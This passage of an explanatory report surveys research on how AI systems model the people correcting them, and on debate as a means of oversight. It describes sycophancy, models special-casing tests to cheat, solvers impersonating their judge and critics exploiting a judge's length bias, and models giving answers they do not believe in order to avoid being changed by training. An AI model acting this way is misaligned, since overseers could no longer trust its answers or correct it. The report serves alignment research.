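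Several popular methods leave this kind of error in place. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. Some developers average several reward models, which helps when each makes different mistakes, but models that all learned from the same hurried raters with the same formula will share this error. Penalising answers with uncertain scores doesn't help much, because the reward model becomes confident as labels accumulate.

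Newer methods rely less on the Bradley–Terry formula. Liu and colleagues describe one that remains reliable if either its model of preferences or its model of the original language model is correct. Others work directly with how often raters prefer one answer to another, without assuming that each answer has a single score. These methods can handle preferences that the formula doesn't fit, but they still take the raters' choices as the standard, so they don't correct for facts that raters overlooked or never saw. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace raters with automatic checks, but no such check exists for tone or for most questions of safety and helpfulness.

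A developer who suspects the feedback model is wrong may therefore gain more from a few better comparisons. If raters had time to check facts as reliably as they judge tone, with β = 2 for both, they would prefer the accurate answer 88% of the time. With 100 such comparisons of each kind, the learner would rank accuracy above friendliness more than 99% of the time.

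## What language models conclude about the people correcting them

Raters' judgements shape a language model before its release, and users correct it in conversation afterwards. Nobody writes down how the model should interpret either kind of correction. If it has a feedback model at all, it learned one in training, and researchers have to infer it from its behaviour.

Models have expectations about people. GPT-4o, for example, predicted that people would gamble much more rationally than they do. But a model could have such an expectation and still not use it when someone corrects it. A more direct test keeps the correction the same and changes what the model knows about the person giving it. A learner with a feedback model should give an objection more weight if it comes from an expert than from someone guessing. If it responds the same way to both, the problem is probably something else,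 perhaps that the model can't work out the right answer or is applying a habit from training too widely.

A correction in conversation adds text that the model reads before it answers again, and its effect normally ends with the conversation. Training changes the model's weights, so its effect lasts.

### Updates that follow the starting view

Even the most suspicious version of the kitchen robot could not expect everything it might hear to make it more confident. The same is true of any reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, because if it expected to become more confident, it would already have reason to be. Its confidence is a martingale, which means that the expected future value equals the current value.

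He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this rule to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, disputed opinions from an online forum, and whether a conference should accept a research paper. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated how strongly each step favoured "yes". The researchers fitted a line to the results:

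change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be close to zero. It was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, so models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.103, a model that starts at 80% moves about 6 points further towards "yes" in one step than a model that starts at 20%. Telling the models to think critically made little difference.

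Even good reasoning can produce a nonzero score across many real questions if the model's starting views are poorly calibrated. If the claims a model rates at 70% are true 90% of the time, good reasoning should raise those ratings on average. But He and colleagues found that higher scores went with worse forecasts. At a score of 0.04, the forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time, which good reasoning from underconfident starting views would not produce.

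This is a kind of entrenchment, but it doesn't show a wrong belief about an overseer, because the models were responding to their own reasoning and no overseer took part. To connect the score with feedback, researchers would have to measure it while people corrected the model, then check whether the score changed with what the model knew about those people.

### Noticing that a fact counts against an answer

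In *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), the evidence does come from outside. A program generates conversations in which new facts can overturn an earlier conclusion, and it works out the correct answer after every message. For example, if kitylus are normally striped and Deraw is a kitylu, the model should conclude that Deraw is striped. If the next message adds that Deraw is an exception, the correct answer to whether Deraw is striped becomes "no". The nonsense words keep models from relying on what they remember about real animals.

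The researchers took cases where a model had just answered "yes" and compared its accuracy when the next fact supported that answer with its accuracy when the fact defeated it. The table gives the difference in percentage points for some of the models. In the first kind of problem, general rules have exceptions, and in the second, members of a category inherit its properties.

| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
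|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 answered correctly in only 3.5% of the cases where a fact should have changed its answer. Extended reasoning almost removed the gap for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, still had a large gap.

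Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the measure can't distinguish it from repetition. A model that always repeated its last answer would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one.

After each fact, the researchers also asked whether it had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini recognised 95% of the defeating facts as weakening it, yet gave the right new answer only 20% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. These models apparently understood and accepted the evidence, so distrust of its source would not explain why they kept their answers. The conversations also gave them little reason for distrust, because they stated which source took priority whenever sources conflicted.

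The order of the questions complicates this finding. When the researchers asked about the effect of the fact first, Gemma-4-31B recognised only 26% of the defeating facts, down from 97%. Answering the main question first seems to have helped the model recognise these facts. A model's understanding of a correction may therefore depend on the preceding question, so it is risky to infer a settled belief from a single answer.

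### Accurate feedback that models fail to use

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models nearly ideal corrections. When a model failed to solve a problem, GPT-4.1 mini explained what had gone wrong. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer, and often a full solution, but could not reveal the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times in all. The nine tasks ranged from school mathematics competitions to general knowledge, and the models included two versions of Claude 3.7.

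Detailed feedback helped a great deal. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised Llama 4 Maverick's final score to 73%, 27 points higher than when the model was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model scored lower than it would have if it had used all the feedback. On the AIME, even the best models fell short by 15 to 25 points.

A second AI model assessed why Claude 3.7 never solved certain problems. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

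One of the study's checks is evidence against the explanation that the models doubted the feedback. A learner that doubts its overseer should resist more when it is more confident in its own answer, as the kitchen robot did, but Jiang and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's initial confidence and how well it did after feedback. The cause of the failures remains unknown. Familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps didn't explain them, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making a model generate 25 answers and discarding the ones it had already tried improved the results but didn't close the gap.

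A follow-up could test whether doubts about the source of feedback hold models back. Researchers could tell one group of models that the feedback comes from someone with the answer key, and another that it comes from a student who is often wrong. If the first group solved no more problems than the second, the models' beliefs about the source would not be what holds them back.

A model can fail to use all of a correction without being harmed by it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports how often models fixed a flawed answer with and without a user's feedback. On realistic examples, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. In conversation, then, honest corrections usually help models, though often not enough to fix the answer.

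### Giving way to any objection

Sycophancy is the opposite failure, in which a model agrees with a user whether or not the user is right. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) cites an evaluation that found sycophancy in 58% of cases.

A language model could abandon correct answers because it has a wrong model of how users give feedback. Suppose it gets 80% of some questions right, and users object to 90% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. After an objection, there is still a 57% chance that its answer was right, so it should keep it. If it assumes that users object to only 5% of right answers, it will put that chance at 18% and change its answer. But a model could also change its answer without any such calculation, because raters rewarded agreement during training.

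Huang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on 1,236 yes-or-no questions, sending up to four consecutive messages that argued for the wrong answer. After each message, they asked the original question again separately and requested only a "yes" or "no", so that polite agreement would not count as a change of mind. GPT-4o-mini kept its right answer 72% of the time, compared with 22% for Llama 3.3-70B and under 4% for the small Llama 3.2-3B. Asking the models to state their confidence made them switch sooner.

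These objections were false, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to an honest correction. They would presumably accept it just as readily, but the next mistaken user could then undo it.

One part of the study resembles the test of changing the speaker. In some conversations a note attributed the message to a member of the model's own group, and in others to a supervisor. The models gave way more often to the supervisor in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, and less often in four. Most of the differences were small, but Mistral 7B gave way noticeably less often to the supervisor on one subject. This is weak evidence that models' responses depend on who is speaking. It doesn't show that they depend on how reliable the speaker is, because a supervisor has power as well as knowledge. Giving the speaker a record of right and wrong answers would be a cleaner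 test.

### When accurate training data teaches agreement

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) showed that training can produce sycophancy even when every example is accurate. They trained Gemma 2B, a small model, on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and asks whether it is right. The model learned to praise the user, confirm the answer and work through the calculation. After training, it also confirmed wrong answers.

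The rules "confirm correct answers" and "confirm every answer" both fit this training data perfectly. More examples of the same kind could not favour the first rule, just as the kitchen robot could not learn from more objections whether its overseer was testing it. Here, however, an overseer could distinguish between the two rules by adding conversations in which the user is wrong.

The trained model might have concluded that users are reliable, or it might have acquired a habit of agreeing. As a comparison for their own method, Wichers and colleagues tried seven instructions warning the trained model that the user might be wrong. Even the best one reduced sycophancy only slightly. A model that agreed because it trusted users should have become more careful after such a warning, so the result suggests a habit. It isn't conclusive, because a model this small may not make good use of a warning.

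### Honest solutions that teach cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was trained on correct answers but still learned to reward hack, which means scoring well by a route the trainer didn't want. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few tests, one of which required a wrong result. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the faulty one.

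The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it wrote special cases 28% of the time. They discarded every solution that cheated and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 honest ones. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more than it had before training. When they kept the instruction during training, cheating fell.

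The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. It mentioned the tests in half of these passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. With the instruction removed, the training data showed a model thinking about passing tests although nobody had asked it to. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that this reasoning influenced the trained model more than the honest solutions that followed it.

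The training method in this case contains a wrong feedback model, because it treats approval of a solution as approval of every word that led to it. A robot arm's learning method makes a similar error when it treats every effect of a person's push as intended. But this doesn't show that the trained network has a false belief about its trainer. Training may just have made the network more likely to think about tests, and therefore to cheat.

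Azarbal and colleagues also considered whether the data passed on the trait through patterns unrelated to its visible content, which can happen when a model learns from data generated by a copy of itself. To check, they repeated the experiment with other OpenAI models. GPT-4o cheated more after training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less after training, but still more than when the instruction stayed in. Hidden patterns therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training on the solutions without the reasoning would show how much the reasoning matters, and the researchers agreed with commenters that this would be a valuable test. They doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

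### Stating the request that would justify the behaviour

Azarbal and colleagues made the training request look more innocent than the one that had produced the solutions. Inoculation prompting does the reverse by adding an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour shown in the training data. The trainer removes this instruction before people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes broadly harmful. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. The resulting model still wrote insecure code, but it gave far fewer harmful answers to other questions. The same sentence also reduced harmful answers with two other training sets, including one whose answers only expressed unusual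 tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

One possible explanation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose training works like an inference about what kind of assistant would give the answers in the data. The initial probability that the assistant is malicious is 1%. A malicious assistant writes insecure code 90% of the time, while a helpful one does so 5% of the time. A single insecure answer then raises the probability of malice to 15%. If the prompt includes a request to be malicious, a helpful assistant that follows instructions might write insecure code 80% of the time. The same answer then raises the probability of malice only to 1.1%, because the request explains the insecure code.

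Tan and colleagues make a similar suggestion about malicious intent, but they also offer a simpler account. An instruction that makes the training answers less surprising leaves less for training to change, so the model changes less overall. This account doesn't require the model to have beliefs about what people intend, and it covers more of the evidence, including cases with no bad intention to explain. For example, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on mathematical answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals but went on answering in English.

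In another experiment, they used a prompt that made sense only to a model that had learned an invented fact, and it worked only after the model had learned that fact. Wichers and colleagues, who developed the same technique independently, similarly found that in four of the five cases they tested, the more strongly an instruction produced the bad behaviour before training, the better it protected against it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

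In one of their instructions, they did state how the trainer would judge the answers, telling a model learning to cheat on programming tests that its score depended only on passing the test. This worked better than training normally and adding a safety instruction later. But so did simply asking for code that would fail on other inputs, so describing the judge was not essential. Researchers could test whether the trainer's purpose itself matters by comparing two instructions that make the behaviour equally unsurprising, only one of which gives a reason for it.

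The method is also sensitive to wording. In the divisor experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy, but telling it to "respond as if" it was correct worked poorly. A learner reasoning about the trainer's purpose would have little reason to treat the two phrasings differently.

The bad lesson may also remain in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, still misbehaved under various system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), at least one of which was harmless. In such cases inoculation had limited when the behaviour appeared but had not removed it. Wichers and colleagues mention a related method, recontextualization, which extends inoculation to reinforcement learning by generating an answer under one prompt and training on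 it under another.

### Models that reason about their trainers

The clearest signs of beliefs about overseers come from models that write out their reasoning. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" when discussing models that reason about whether they are in training or a test. It gives the example of a test in which the model should refuse dangerous instructions. A model may correctly work out that this is a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. This would be a false belief about its overseer, and a low mark for obeying might not correct it if the model attributed the mark to something else.

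Even written reasoning can be hard to interpret. Late in one stage of training, OpenAI sometimes found a model's reasoning so elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was being tested. A stated belief may also have no effect on what the model does. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes being able to explain an action's consequences from using that knowledge to choose. GPT-5-mini showed a small case of this gap when it failed to act on facts it had recognised as important.

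Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour reflects beliefs. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes one view, that odd behaviour comes from habits that were useful in training but no longer serve a purpose, and an opposing view, that growing evidence across models contradicts this. Telling a model that the rewards had changed would help to separate the two. A model acting on a belief about rewards should adapt at once, while a habit would probably persist until further training removed it.

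Some models may also consider what training will do to them. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* says there is evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour based on how it will affect later versions of the model, which some of them describe as their future selves. If a model did this to protect goals it mistakenly thought its developers wanted, it might protect the wrong goals from the feedback that should correct them.

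Suppose a model believes one answer is right but thinks training will reward another. It might give the second answer to keep training from changing its view. Feedback can act only on the answer the model gives, so the overseer would approve of an answer the model doesn't believe, and the model's actual belief would go uncorrected.

The model might give the expected answer out of a habit of matching what graders want, without having reasoned this way. It could also be right about its overseer, since the process might really reward the expected answer.

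To separate belief from habit, researchers could ask the model the same question twice, once with good evidence that training will follow and once without it. If the model gave the expected answer only in the first case, a belief about training would be the likely cause, but if it gave that answer both times, habit would be the better explanation.

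## Verdicts in AI debate

An overseer may approve a wrong answer because she can't see what is wrong with it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving a second model an incentive to point out the error. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training on the judge's verdicts, which replace the ratings used in RLHF, makes both models more likely to argue in ways that win.

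In theory, debate lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that need limited memory but may take a very long time to solve. The same judge could settle only questions in NP, whose answers have short proofs, by checking answers directly. In a first test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two programs competed to convince it.

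The central assumption of AI debate is that a debater finds it easier to tell the truth than to lie, according to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018). Leike and colleagues ask whether this holds for claims that are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### What a debater learns from a verdict

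A debater can learn from a single verdict only which side won, but over many verdicts it learns what persuades this judge. Pretrained models also start out knowing a lot about human judgement, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models tended to prefer the side that suited a judge's described persona over the side they had favoured beforehand, although they were more persuasive when arguing for their own view.

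Persuasive arguments match the truth only if the judge's errors are not systematic. If she picks the wrong side at random in 30% of debates, an honest debater still wins 70% of the time, so honesty is the better strategy. Another judge might always be wrong in debates that depend on statistics, which make up 30% of the total, and always right in the rest. She is also right 70% of the time, but her debaters will learn to argue for the false side whenever statistics matter.

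A judge's sincere mistake can also outlast its cause. In an invented series of debates about medicines, the best evidence is a valid but hard-to-follow statistical argument, which the judge finds unconvincing and accepts 20% of the time. A simple story about one patient wins 50% of the time. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of using the statistical argument rather than the story by the ratio of their win rates, 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. If the debaters start by using both equally often, after ten rounds they use the statistical argument about once in 10,000 times.

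The judge then takes a statistics course and would now accept the argument 80% of the time. With 100 debates in each round and one argument from each side, the debaters use it only about once every 48 rounds. Nearly all her verdicts are about patients' stories, so the debaters can't tell from them that she has changed. Their model of her, which was right when they learned it, is now wrong. She is also unlikely to discover her earlier mistake, because she hardly ever hears the argument. She could fix both problems by requiring the debaters to use it in a few debates each round, much as the manager who underestimated his project needed to try a higher level of effort.

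Competition should help, since a debater that tried the argument again would beat an opponent that stuck to stories. But the two debaters are often copies of one model, so both avoid the argument for the same reason. Before the course, competition would not have helped, because neither debater could gain from an argument the judge rejected.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The case for competition is stronger when the judge can recognise an error once someone points to it. In a recursive debate, one side breaks its claim into parts, the other picks a part to attack, and they repeat this until the judge has only one small step to check. If they split an argument of 1,000 steps into ten parts each time, an opponent that knows which step is false can lead the judge to it in three rounds.

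In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. If one step in 1,000 is false and the opponent has to guess which one, the guess will be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. After a wrong guess, the judge examines a true step, correctly finds nothing wrong with it, and rules for the dishonest debater, who is then rewarded for a false argument.

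For example, a debater could claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find it. The debater may not know which one is false either.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) responds by changing the opponent's task. The opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, and the other debater, the prover, must show that one of these estimates is wrong. In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator can give every step 99.9%. These estimates imply one false step on average, which is enough reason to doubt the conclusion. A prover that can't locate the false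 step can't show that any estimate is far off.

In the outline of the proof, if the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts. Even if every part were off by that much, the errors would add up to only 1/q, or 0.1% here.

The same small doubts would also defeat a sound argument that needed every one of its 1,000 steps. The guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions hold under small changes in these probabilities. Shared errors cause another problem. Two claims that are each 90% likely have an 81% chance of both being true if they are independent, but a 90% chance if they are always either both true or both false. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that existing debate protocols have a good way to combine such correlated evidence.

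### Judges whose errors lean one way

Even a perfect method for finding the crucial step fails if the judge gets that step wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), addresses this problem. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of some collection of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim may then change the judge's answers to any questions it likes, up to a share ε of the collection. With ideal debaters, a claim wins only if some argument for it would survive every possible set of errors up to that size.

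The weak point is the choice of questions. A judge may be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask her, but debaters trained to win may steer towards those. If half of their debates end on a question from that 1%, she will be wrong in half of them. Developers can at least see which questions trained debaters end on, so they could ask experts to recheck a sample. A commenter on the proposal raised the opposite worry, that if only a few questions bear on a true claim, the attacker could overwrite the answers to all of them and the claim would lose.

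Adding judges can make a verdict more or less accurate. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. On a question that misleads most people, where each judge is right 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time.

### Judges who already hold a view

The first experiments with language models tested whether listening to a debate helps a judge, but didn't train the debaters on the verdicts. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found little consistent benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Part of the gain that Khan and colleagues found may therefore have come from the quoted evidence.

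Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges with prior beliefs. They asked 507 people, across five versions of the experiment, about unfamiliar technology, such as whether anyone has built a working quantum computer. About half started with the right general belief. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one assigned answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Debate corrected more beliefs than it damaged, but people still chose the false claim after more than two in five debates.

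The results for AI judges varied. Carro and colleagues tested some models as they were and instructed others to hold a false belief about the topic.

| Judge | Belief it was told to hold | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 85% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 13% | 8% |
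| GPT-5.2 | False | 17% | 6% |

In the last two rows, the judge was wrong more often after hearing both sides. If developers trained debaters on that Claude judge's verdicts, the false side would win 92% of the time, and the debaters would learn to argue for it. The judge's instructions may exaggerate the effect, because the judge had to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

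Carro and colleagues also combined people's answers into group votes, giving more weight to confident people. Accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI judges, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

People also respond to presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (getting people to fix on an early piece of information). These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. People also found the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed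 at least one AI judge, so the tactics may have a smaller effect in typical debates. They instructed the debaters to use these tactics and did not study whether training would produce them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. This explanation for the benefit is still tentative because it rests on only five pairings. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

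### Training on the verdicts

Training debaters makes the judge's task harder, because they can learn her weaknesses. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after they trained debaters to win. They saw no such gain when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent.

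*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favor. Without an opponent, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments.

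In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded for the share of verdicts the solver lost. The judge remained about as accurate as before. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Even with the limit, it learned to attack correct solutions, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm them. In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. Yet when they trained it to say whether solutions were correct, it learned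 to do so accurately. A debater that can identify the correct verdict may therefore still struggle to convince the judge of it.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic in a similar way. The critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections. In one format, it agreed with the solution, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The solver's accuracy still rose, perhaps because a correct solution remained its best chance of winning. The published curves come from a single random seed, so other runs could turn out differently.

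None of these experiments tested whether honest verdicts entrench a debater's false belief about its judge. Kenton et al. and Wells et al. kept the judge fixed during training. That judge was flawed, and the tactics their models learned worked on it, so the models had learned something true about it.

To test for entrenchment, researchers could train debaters with a judge that rejects one kind of valid argument, then switch to a judge that accepts it. A second group would train only with the new judge. If the first group still avoided the argument long after the second had learned to use it, the old verdicts would be slowing the first group's learning. As with models that reason about their trainers, telling some of the first group about the switch would help show whether they avoid the argument out of habit or because they believe the judge still rejects it.
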